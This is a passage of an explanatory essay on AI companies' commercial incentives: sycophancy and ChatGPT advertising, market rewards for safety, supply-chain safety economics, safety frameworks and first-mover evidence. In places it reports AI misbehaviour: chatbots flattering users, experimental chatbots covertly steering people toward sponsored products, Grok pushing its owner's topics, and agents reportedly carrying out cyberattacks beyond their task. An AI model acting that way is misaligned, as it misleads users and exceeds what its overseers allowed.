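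The comparison exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the alternative was a chatbot that condemned what they had done. According to the study's 2025 preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, one chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would not want to return to the second. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral answers as agreement. They also measured what participants said they would do after one conversation, not whether they came back. So the experiments give good evidence that flattery affects judgment, but weaker evidence that it is profitable. All of the models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones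 may flatter less.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. In December 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million subscribed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). On February 9, OpenAI started showing advertisements on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October it was selling them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had tried them, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026).

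To choose ads for ChatGPT, an AI agent reads the conversation, guesses what the user might buy and writes a search query for matching ads, which compete in an auction. A user who asks about a hiking trip and later about a shoe brand may see an ad for hiking shoes, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. The agent can also draw on past chats if users leave personalization on. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for each click or have the system aim for a result such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore earns more when it can tell what users are about to buy and when they act on the ads.

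OpenAI has set itself rules against the obvious abuses. It says that ads are labeled and separate from the answers, and do not influence them. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports two more commitments, that OpenAI "does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. The company also keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. These promises concern internal decisions that outsiders have few ways to check.

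Experiments suggest why the separation matters. In Salvi and colleagues' *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a real e-book to keep while researchers secretly marked some titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot instructed to promote them, in one version without letting the user notice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), summarizing the results from 2,012 participants, reports that the chatbot's persuasion made people much more likely to pick a sponsored book than the search page did. But when the researchers offered $1 in exchange for the book, the persuaded group did not value their choices significantly less, so the chatbot did not measurably leave them worse off, at least for something as cheap as an e-book.

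*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a mild nudge from the business running the chatbot. Users can protect themselves, if they know to, by asking for a comparison table. Doing so cut such recommendations to about 2% of their former rate in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. These tests show what a model will do under a seller's instructions, so they are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favor advertisers.

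The temptation may grow with the ad business. On the Monday after Thanksgiving, a peak day for online shopping, OpenAI sold ads at a pace of $3 billion a year, according to *ChatGPT-Werbung erreicht Jahrestempo von 3 Milliarden Dollar*. Even at that holiday pace, ads would equal only about 6% of the company's revenue. But OpenAI told investors in the spring that it expected $100 billion from ads in 2030, though the research firm Recon Analytics expects less than half of that. Of 30 large brands, 52% had trouble earning back what they spent on ChatGPT ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*. If that continues, OpenAI will have to make the ads work better, and the easiest ways may be to use more personal information or to bring ads closer to the conversation. It is already testing agents that businesses sponsor.

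### The comparison with social media

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "algorithmic feeds are the first at-scale misaligned AIs", according to jasmi.news. Social media companies earn most of their money from ads, so they rank posts to keep people on the site. They have also struggled to find a ranking measure that users would endorse. In 2012 YouTube began favoring videos that people watched for longer, because ranking by clicks had promoted videos with misleading titles, but the new measure promoted whatever was hardest to stop watching.

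Facebook's history is unusually well documented because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. The *Washington Post* used them to report that in 2017 Facebook started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when it ranked posts. Facebook's own researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. The company cut the angry face's weight in steps, to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and were as active on the site as before.

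So a company can keep a harmful measure for years even when dropping it would cost very little. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but the flattery was so crude that users posted screenshots of it as jokes. A milder version might have survived, as milder flattery did in all the models Cheng and colleagues tested. Outsiders may also find a chatbot harder to monitor than a social media feed, because a chatbot writes each answer for one person in private, while many people see the same popular post.

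Chatbots also have different economics from social networks. One more minute of scrolling costs a social network almost nothing and lets it show another ad, while each chatbot answer uses computing power that the company could sell to someone else. The company may therefore lose money on a free user who chats all night.

Companion products come closer to the social media model. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI give a chatbot a lasting personality, and people use it as a friend or romantic partner. A coding assistant has succeeded if the user finishes early and leaves, but a companion app sells companionship, so it loses a customer when a user makes human friends and stops opening it. General chatbots can play the same role. Nearly a third of American teenagers talk to an AI instead of a person for serious conversations, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. Some people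 plainly find comfort in this, but a company can't tell them from people who are becoming lonelier because of it just by measuring time spent. Several families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers.

### Would customers, subscriptions or public ownership fix it?

An AI company may lose users if its chatbot flatters them. Someone who loses money on a bad plan may blame the chatbot that praised it, and a business that pays for working software gains little from praise for broken code. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in December that investors asked about trust first, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*.

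How much this restrains a company depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose flattery brings in an extra 10 now and loses 15 in sales three years later. If the company discounts future income by 10% a year, it counts the later loss as 11.3, so flattery doesn't pay. If it discounts by 20%, it counts the loss as 8.7, so flattery is profitable. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reported that in December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's main measure. The new measure includes sales lost later and gives OpenAI less reason to collect idle free users. But Brockman also wrote that two years is an extremely long time in AI and that most projects should aim at something like six months, 凤凰网科技 reported. He exempted some long-term investments and told employees to resist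 pressures that get in the way of the mission.

Customers also have to notice the problem before they will leave over it. People who think a flattering chatbot is objective will not switch to a more honest one.

Subscriptions remove part of the conflict. A subscriber pays the same whether a task takes ten minutes or ten hours, and the longer conversation costs the company more. The company also doesn't have to serve advertisers. Altman drew this contrast in 2025, saying that "ads on a Google search are dependent on Google doing badly". But the company still needs subscribers to renew, and it can get them to do so by making them dependent as well as by being useful. Many companion apps charge subscriptions, which suggests that removing ads is not enough.

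A non-profit or a government would have its own distorted measures. A charity that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks would get the same flattery, and it might want high user numbers to show its donors. A state developer might reward answers that please officials. Private owners can also distort a model for reasons other than profit. jasmi.news describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and interprets this as a model serving its owner, Elon Musk, instead of its users. Changing the owner would therefore not remove the problem of measurement, but owners may not be equally tempted to keep a harmful measure, since a non-profit can drop it without losing income while a company may have to give up sales.

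### Business choices and technical problems

One way to separate the two is to ask what a company could change now if it wanted to. Without any scientific discovery, it could stop showing ads, give less weight to approval clicks, test for flattery, delay a model that worries its testers, or pay for safeguards that mostly protect outsiders. The essay on jasmi.news puts GPT-4o's sycophancy in this category, since OpenAI made the model less flattering once it decided to.

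That is only partly right. OpenAI could go back to an older version, but it had not foreseen that several apparently good changes would produce a bad one together. No one has a reliable way to measure what each of a billion people would want on reflection. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings pushes a model toward agreement even if nobody hopes to profit from it. The evidence from 2025 fits this explanation. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in models from companies with very different businesses, including several models that anyone can download. They finished testing months before ChatGPT carried its first ad, so advertising can't have caused the sycophancy they found. A wish to please customers may still have contributed, because it gave companies a reason to use this kind of training and little reason to look for its faults.

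Better alignment methods would help with the technical problem but could make the commercial one worse. A company that can control its model precisely can make it serve the user's long-term interests or increase an advertiser's sales. A model that does exactly what its operator intends "can still deliver a drug advert to an addict", according to the jasmi.news essay.

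## The case that markets reward safety and that delay is costly

Some people expect the market to reward safety because customers will pay for it. A bank that gives its customers a chatbot does not want it to leak account details or promise refunds the bank never offered. The bank will pay more for a model that avoids these mistakes, so an AI company that wants its business has to learn how to prevent them. Many who hold this view accept that profit can also lead companies to neglect safety, but they think critics underestimate how much it encourages safety. Others argue that delay is itself a danger, because people die waiting for medicines that better AI would help to find.

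### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, is the usual example. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes Amodei's view that "businesses value trust and reliability". A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. By then Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number on course to spend over $100,000 annually had grown sevenfold in a year. Amodei also argued that selling to businesses avoids the temptations of advertising.

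Much of this safety work also improves the product, as training on human feedback did. A coding assistant that deletes files after the user told it not to is both misaligned and a bad product. CIO Dive reports that Amodei saw no conflict between making models safe and "having the best model". In a 2025 statement, Amodei noted that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months while the company deployed AI "thoughtfully and responsibly".

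These figures show that a company can advertise its caution and still grow very fast, but not that customers were paying for the caution. Kahn concludes that Claude won business largely because it did better than its rivals at tasks such as coding. The drug maker Novo Nordisk used it to cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has also said that Anthropic's people are already under great commercial pressure and "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety ...". This suggests that not every safety measure attracts customers.

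Some investors want to sell safety as a product. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, runs a fund that backs companies making safeguards for AI. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares them to the $300 billion cybersecurity industry, which he credits with making online business possible. He concedes that some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human survival, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions".

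That concession leads to the main objection, which is that customers pay to prevent failures that they can see and that hurt them. A bank notices when its chatbot leaks an account number, but it doesn't notice that the same model would help a stranger develop a biological weapon. If two models cost the same and only one has a filter against such requests, the bank may well prefer the one without it, because the filter sometimes blocks legitimate questions too.

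Safety is also hard to advertise to the public. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic's warnings reassure engineers, business buyers and investors but make everyone else more afraid of AI. By the 1930s, airlines were keeping mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements, because these might make passengers think of crashes. An airline still has strong reasons to avoid crashes, but gains little by telling passengers it is safer than its rivals.

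### Who pays for safety in a chain of companies

Many people use AI through a company that built its product on somebody else's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzes a supply chain in which one provider trains a language model and several competing firms pay to use it. These firms could be travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a canceled booking, the agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation, while the provider loses nothing directly.

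The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally the agencies compete for customers. The provider's training helps all the agencies, but it suits each one's needs less well than the agency's own training.

Competition raises the agencies' spending because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. A single owner of all the agencies would ignore that gain, since it would be taking customers from itself. In Tsoy's model, an agency values a given cut in its costs more than the industry as a whole does, by a factor of

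(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where *m* is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3. If doubling the safety training halves the number of accidents, each agency then chooses about 53% more training than would maximize the industry's profit. The extra spending is not wasted. Counting customers' gains from cheaper travel as well as profits, the best level would be 58% above the one that maximizes profit.

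However, adding competitors can reduce safety. Each new rival takes some sales, and an agency with fewer sales gains less by preventing accidents. In this example, going from two agencies to five lowers the level of training each one wants by about 17%, though the provider may make up the difference.

The provider may spend too little on safety because it cannot collect the full value of its work. Suppose $1 million of extra safety training would save five agencies $300,000 each, a total of $1.5 million. If the provider can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it gets $750,000 back and does not do the training. The agencies would all be better off if they paid for it together, but each bargains separately. If they add the missing training themselves, the chatbots end up just as safe, but every agency pays for the same work. If they add none, the chatbots' safety depends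 only on the provider's spending.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful. In Tsoy's model, the agencies also ignore any harm that costs them nothing, and nobody gains by releasing first. The model therefore applies best to everyday faults in products already on sale, and it leaves open whether a company would delay a new AI system to make it safer.

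### How buyers and investors react to failures

If markets reward safety, they should also punish carelessness. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that managing AI safety risks poorly could damage its brand and results, NDTV Profit reported. It also warned that flaws found after release might force the company to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. But such warnings are weak evidence, because companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, as a finance professor told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

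Share prices do sometimes fall sharply after an AI product makes a mistake. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in one day after Reuters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard. Investors may have been punishing carelessness, or they may have been punishing Google for falling behind Microsoft, which had shown its own AI search engine the day before. If companies concluded that investors were punishing Google for being behind, they would hurry more.

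Customers are often slower to leave than investors. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Its shares fell 11% that day. Yet the company later reported keeping about 97% of its subscription revenue, and by November its share price had returned to its level before the failure. Replacing security software is expensive, and switching to another AI model can be too.

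Market incentives for safety ought to work well for airlines, since a crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) that a serious accident lowered the value of an airline's shares by about 1% on average. That was much less than the accident cost society, and they found little evidence that passengers then avoided the airline. Flying nevertheless became very safe, but governments certify aircraft and investigate crashes, so market incentives can't be the whole explanation.

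Evidence about AI companies is thinner. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of it in August. If customers had punished OpenAI, Anthropic should have gained. Instead, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes mainly to how good each company's models were in practice. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's models had been involved in similar but milder incidents, so customers who wanted a supplier with a clean record could not get one by switching to Anthropic.

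Companies seem to lose even less when they harm outsiders. In January 2026, while users of xAI's chatbot Grok were making sexualized images of real people without their consent, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Investors had probably committed most of the money before the scandal grew, so the timing is weak evidence of their views. But much of the pressure to restrict the feature came from governments. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation.

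### A race to the top

A careful company might also change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top. In the explanation Dubach (2026) gives in *Two Anthropics*, a company with one of the best models can hire leading alignment researchers, governments listen to it, and its rivals copy its safety practices after seeing that they work.

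The best test so far is the spread of safety frameworks. These are published documents in which a company says which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first prominent one in 2023, and others followed:

| Date | What companies published | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | The White House obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies |
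| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain was asking leading companies for their safety policies before a summit in November |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and a draft from xAI | The Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul promises |
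| September 2025 | | California passed a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks |

By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with such policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic, before any law required it, and Dubach notes that their frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's. That fits the race to the top, but he adds that the companies may have developed similar documents independently because they faced similar pressure from regulators.

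The dates partly support both explanations. Governments were asking for safety promises before Anthropic published its policy. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published within weeks of an official deadline, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Yet officials may have found it easier to ask for frameworks because one already existed. If so, Anthropic influenced its rivals more through governments than through competition for customers.

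Publishing a framework is also much easier than delaying a product, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence that more demanding precautions are spreading. A company can change its framework when the rules become inconvenient, and Dubach cites a report in *Time* that Anthropic replaced its main safety pledge with a non-binding framework in 2026. His stricter test is whether safety practices spread between companies faster than new capabilities do. Based on evidence up to May 2026, he thinks capabilities were spreading faster.

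Even when the strategy works, it requires a careful company to be one of the leaders it wants to influence. The company must therefore build the powerful models it worries about and give its rivals another competitor to beat. Anthropic would answer that those rivals would build such models anyway. In the same essay that calls for pacing, Amodei himself says that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Anthropic also warned its investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit.

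### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also delay a release. Choi and colleagues find that companies with unreliable tests sometimes prefer to let a rival take the risk of releasing first.

In the earlier example, each product had a 20% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe product cost its maker a liability of 4.5. Tests caught every fault. Suppose instead that they catch only half, and that the companies use such similar methods that their products are either both safe or both unsafe. A company that enters later can then learn everything it needs to know from its rival's experience. If the first mover keeps 55% of the market, each company can expect these profits over the two periods:

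| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Wait and test | 0.36 | 0.06 |

A company does slightly better by waiting if its rival releases, because it learns whether its own product is safe without having to release it, but it does much better by releasing if the rival waits. So one company goes first and the other holds back. However, when the first mover keeps 60% of the market, waiting for a rival is worth only 0.32, and both release immediately.

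Both companies may even hold back when they would each earn more if both released. If the chance of danger is 25% and tests catch three-quarters of faults, each company expects a profit of 0.13 if both wait and 0.19 if both release. But each does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, and a company that released alone would expect only 0.04. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, though it is insufficient only in terms of the companies' combined profit. They find that when an accident would do great harm to society, it is usually best for both companies to wait, so the companies' reluctance can protect the public.

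This is a benefit of competition, but it has limits. When one company goes first, its product is in effect tested on its customers and everyone nearby. The second company learns of a fault in time only if the fault appears quickly. In the model, companies can also withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. That would not be true of an AI model that copied itself to other computers, or one whose weights the company had published for anyone to download.

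### What delay costs

Some advocates of speed consider caution the greater danger. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His argument could be right even though his firm would profit from faster development. Amodei, who wants to slow down, agrees that AI could save lives. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

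Delay also has an economic cost. Suppose AI would raise the growth of a $110 trillion world economy from 3% to 5% a year. A one-year delay would leave the economy about 2% smaller in every later year, an annual loss that would start at more than $2 trillion.

Whether a delay would save lives overall depends on how much it would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, that equals the expected loss from a 0.075% chance of extinction, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the reduction would only need to exceed 0.75 points. On these numbers, anyone who thinks the risk is several percent, and that a year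 of research would remove a good part of it, should accept the delay.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether waiting makes anyone safer. Waiting would not help if researchers learned little in the extra year, or if a less careful developer took the lead. Kahn reports that Vice President JD Vance and others in the Trump administration have worried that safety efforts would hold the United States back in its competition with China. Amodei shares part of this worry and writes that not building AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

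Speed may also bring the benefits forward by less than its advocates expect. A new drug still has to pass clinical trials, and doctors can use today's models while a company tests the next one. A serious accident could also delay the benefits longer than the precautions would have. Ralston argues that progress in AI will stall unless companies reduce its risks, because people will not use AI they do not trust. More than three-quarters of Americans already trust AI only rarely or sometimes, according to a poll that Gioino cites. Amodei, however, blames this on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised.

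Advocates of speed add that competition limits the power of any one company. Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) argues that large AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can, but that governments must not shield them from competitors. Kahn reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of exaggerating threats to win rules that it could meet more easily than its rivals could. Customers do benefit from having a choice. The design company Figma uses Claude for one product and models from OpenAI and Google for others, so none of the three can easily dictate terms to it.

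But competition limits a company's power only while its rivals stay close behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the most dangerous. A company with a long lead could take more precautions without losing that lead, but customers and governments would have less power to make it take them.

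## Does being first pay, and does hurrying lower quality?

The argument that competition lowers safety assumes that being first gives a company a lasting advantage and that hurrying makes its work worse. Researchers have tested both assumptions outside AI, in markets that go back to the nineteenth century and in a field of biology with unusually good records. The evidence that hurrying lowers quality is stronger than the evidence that being first gives a lasting advantage.

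### What a pioneer gains and risks

Around 1980, business schools taught that a company should enter a new market before anyone else. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), Lieberman and Montgomery argue that going first helps only if something such as a patent or high switching costs protects the company's lead.

Followers have advantages too. They can learn from the pioneer's successes and mistakes, and let the pioneer pay for teaching customers what the product is for. Lieberman and Montgomery cite 1981 research that found imitators duplicated patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and duplicated 60% of them within four years. A pioneer may also be slow to change because a better product would take sales from its old one. Digital Equipment Corporation did very well as a pioneer of the minicomputer, then failed when personal computers arrived.

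Pioneers do better on market share than on profit. Among money market funds, the first to enter had an average share of 29%, the second 19% and the third 6%. But a large study of business units by William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for only about 12 to 14 years, and less profitable after that. A temporary advantage can still give companies a reason to race. An investor who discounts future income by 20% a year values a dollar earned in year 13 at about nine cents, so profits in the first dozen years matter far more to that investor than later ones.

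Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Excellent engineers may be the reason a company both enters first and succeeds, in which case it might have done just as well entering a year later.

### Counting the companies that died

Much of the older evidence that pioneers have an advantage came from surveys of companies that were still in business, which left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt. In one widely used database, 52% of businesses said they had been "one of the pioneers" in their market.

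Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using magazines and books, many of them written while the markets were new. They could identify the first company to sell the product in 36 of the categories. They also looked at "early leaders", the companies with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | Pioneers in the historical study | Early leaders in the historical study |
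|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

Leaving out failed companies explains about half of the difference in market share. Surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, which falls to 10% when failed pioneers are counted as zero. Golder and Tellis think much of the rest arises because people tend to misremember successful companies as the first. For example, some researchers had treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, but Trommer's Red Letter went on sale 14 years earlier.

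Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War. This doesn't show that waiting causes success, because Golder and Tellis selected the early leaders for being successful already, while their pioneers include every kind of company.

The results also depend on how one defines a market. The study treats Xerox as a follower because 3M sold a copying machine nine years before it. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying on plain paper, which they consider a separate market. The study also counts a brand as a failure if it stopped selling, so a founder who sold out to a larger company for a large sum could count as a failure. But Golder and Tellis deliberately included famous pioneers and long-lasting brands, which should have made pioneers look more successful than they are.

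Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. He thinks being first helps in some circumstances, and that nobody has fully solved the problem of failed companies missing from the data.

### Fast followers

Costas Markides and Paul Geroski studied 20 markets created over a century and found that the companies that opened them rarely dominated them later. Their article *Colonizers and Consolidators* (strategy+business, 2003) describes a common pattern in which a new technology attracts many small companies with different designs. Eventually customers settle on one design, most of the early companies disappear, and the winners are those that then spend heavily on factories, brands and distribution. More than 1,000 companies had tried to make cars in the United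 States by 1908, but only seven carmakers were left by the late 1950s. The first online bookstore opened in 1991, four years before Amazon.

Markides and Geroski advise large companies to let others open a market and to enter just as the winning design emerges. This is a plausible reading of their cases, but it is easier to tell which design won, and when, in hindsight. The advice also doesn't remove the pressure to hurry and may only delay it, because a company that waits must then grow faster than every other company that waited.

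Pioneers are most vulnerable when technology changes quickly. A 2016 study of European mobile phone companies, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Lieberman and Montgomery add that rivals can overtake a pioneer most easily when customers agree about which product is better. Both conditions hold in AI, where companies replace their models every few months and many buyers compare them on the same tests.

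Competitors also arrive sooner than they used to. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

### Who was first in AI, and who leads now

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and Anthropic released competing chatbots within four months. Earlier chatbots included ELIZA, which imitated a therapist in 1966, and BlenderBot 3, which Meta put online in August 2022. In Golder and Tellis's terms, ChatGPT was therefore an early leader, not a pioneer.

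ChatGPT still leads, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Its share of web visits to AI assistants fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 13.6% to 25.0% and Anthropic's Claude from 2.3% to 9.6%, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). The marketing agency Graphite counted phone apps as well as websites for July to September and found that ChatGPT had 81.4% of the traffic, Claude 6.8% and Gemini 5%, as *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports. In the United States, which generates less than a tenth of that traffic, ChatGPT's share of daily app users fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*.

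Customers do not seem to be locked in. Kantrowitz reports that 20% of chatbot users had at least two chatbot apps by the end of 2025, up from 5% two years earlier. Using a second chatbot costs little, and a user who has two can easily move most questions from one to the other.

Web traffic is also a poor guide to revenue. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their revenue from coding tools and from businesses that connect their own software to a model, and web visits don't capture either. Anthropic appears to have at least caught up with OpenAI in revenue. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to about $68 billion a year, against roughly $50 billion for OpenAI.

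The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) attributes this partly to focus, since OpenAI spent money on many products while Anthropic concentrated on coding and business customers. It adds that OpenAI, as the first mover, attracted the most public scrutiny and lawsuits. This is one commentator's explanation, but it resembles the older cases in which a pioneer faced burdens that its followers avoided.

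Anthropic wasn't first in coding either. In 2021 GitHub began testing Copilot, which used an OpenAI model to suggest code as programmers typed. In March 2024, almost a year before Anthropic released Claude Code, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, an agent meant to finish whole programming tasks by itself. The leader has also changed among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama models were the best known in 2023. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis. By October 2026, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, was the best open one at cybersecurity tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

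### How long a technical lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how far open models trail closed ones, which only their makers can run. It takes the best open model's test score and finds when a closed model first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does the same with scores from different tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by a British government institute that tests AI.

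| Follower and leader | Ability tested | Lag | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | General | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | General | 3.4 months | June 2026 | yaroslavvb |
| Open and closed models | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 | Semafor |
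| Open and closed models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

These figures may understate the lead because outsiders can test only released models, not ones such as the canceled GPT-6.1 Astra.

A company with a four-month lead that delays a model by one month gives up a quarter of that lead. The delay costs it revenue, since customers pay for the best model while it is the best, but nothing so far suggests that the company would lose the market for good. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, distinguish a race that ends when somebody reaches the goal from a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. AI has so far looked like a perpetual race. Companies in such a race still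 have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small, but they can recover from a late release. Askell and her coauthors, who worked at OpenAI at the time, also acknowledge that AI might have no first-mover advantage, which would make a race to the bottom less likely.

### What scientists lose when a rival publishes first

Studying whether hurry harms quality requires many similar projects and an objective way to grade them. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have both. Before publishing a shape, they deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps it hidden until around the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later.

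Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find 1,611 races in which two or more teams had independently finished the same structure before any of them published. These races allow a fairer comparison of winners and losers than usual. Better teams may normally both finish first and attract more readers, but here the losers had also completed their work, and the winner was hard to predict, with famous laboratories sometimes losing to obscure ones. Hill and Stein also adjusted for remaining differences between the teams, such as experience and university standing.

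Coming second clearly hurts scientists, but the winner gets far from all the credit. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or about 44% of the pair's total. It was only 2.6% less likely to be published, though almost 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. The losing scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations.

### Does competition make the work worse?

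In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein asked whether scientists do worse work on proteins that many teams want to solve. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before starting work on it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

The promising proteins were 60% more likely to be part of a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter. The quality measures are technical, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can resolve, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the work.

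Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could also explain the lower quality of their structures. Adjusting for measures of difficulty hardly changed the result, but those measures can be incomplete. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, whose government-funded researchers solve a wide range of proteins to help later research. These researchers care less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the lower quality, the quality of these groups' structures should fall just as much for promising proteins.

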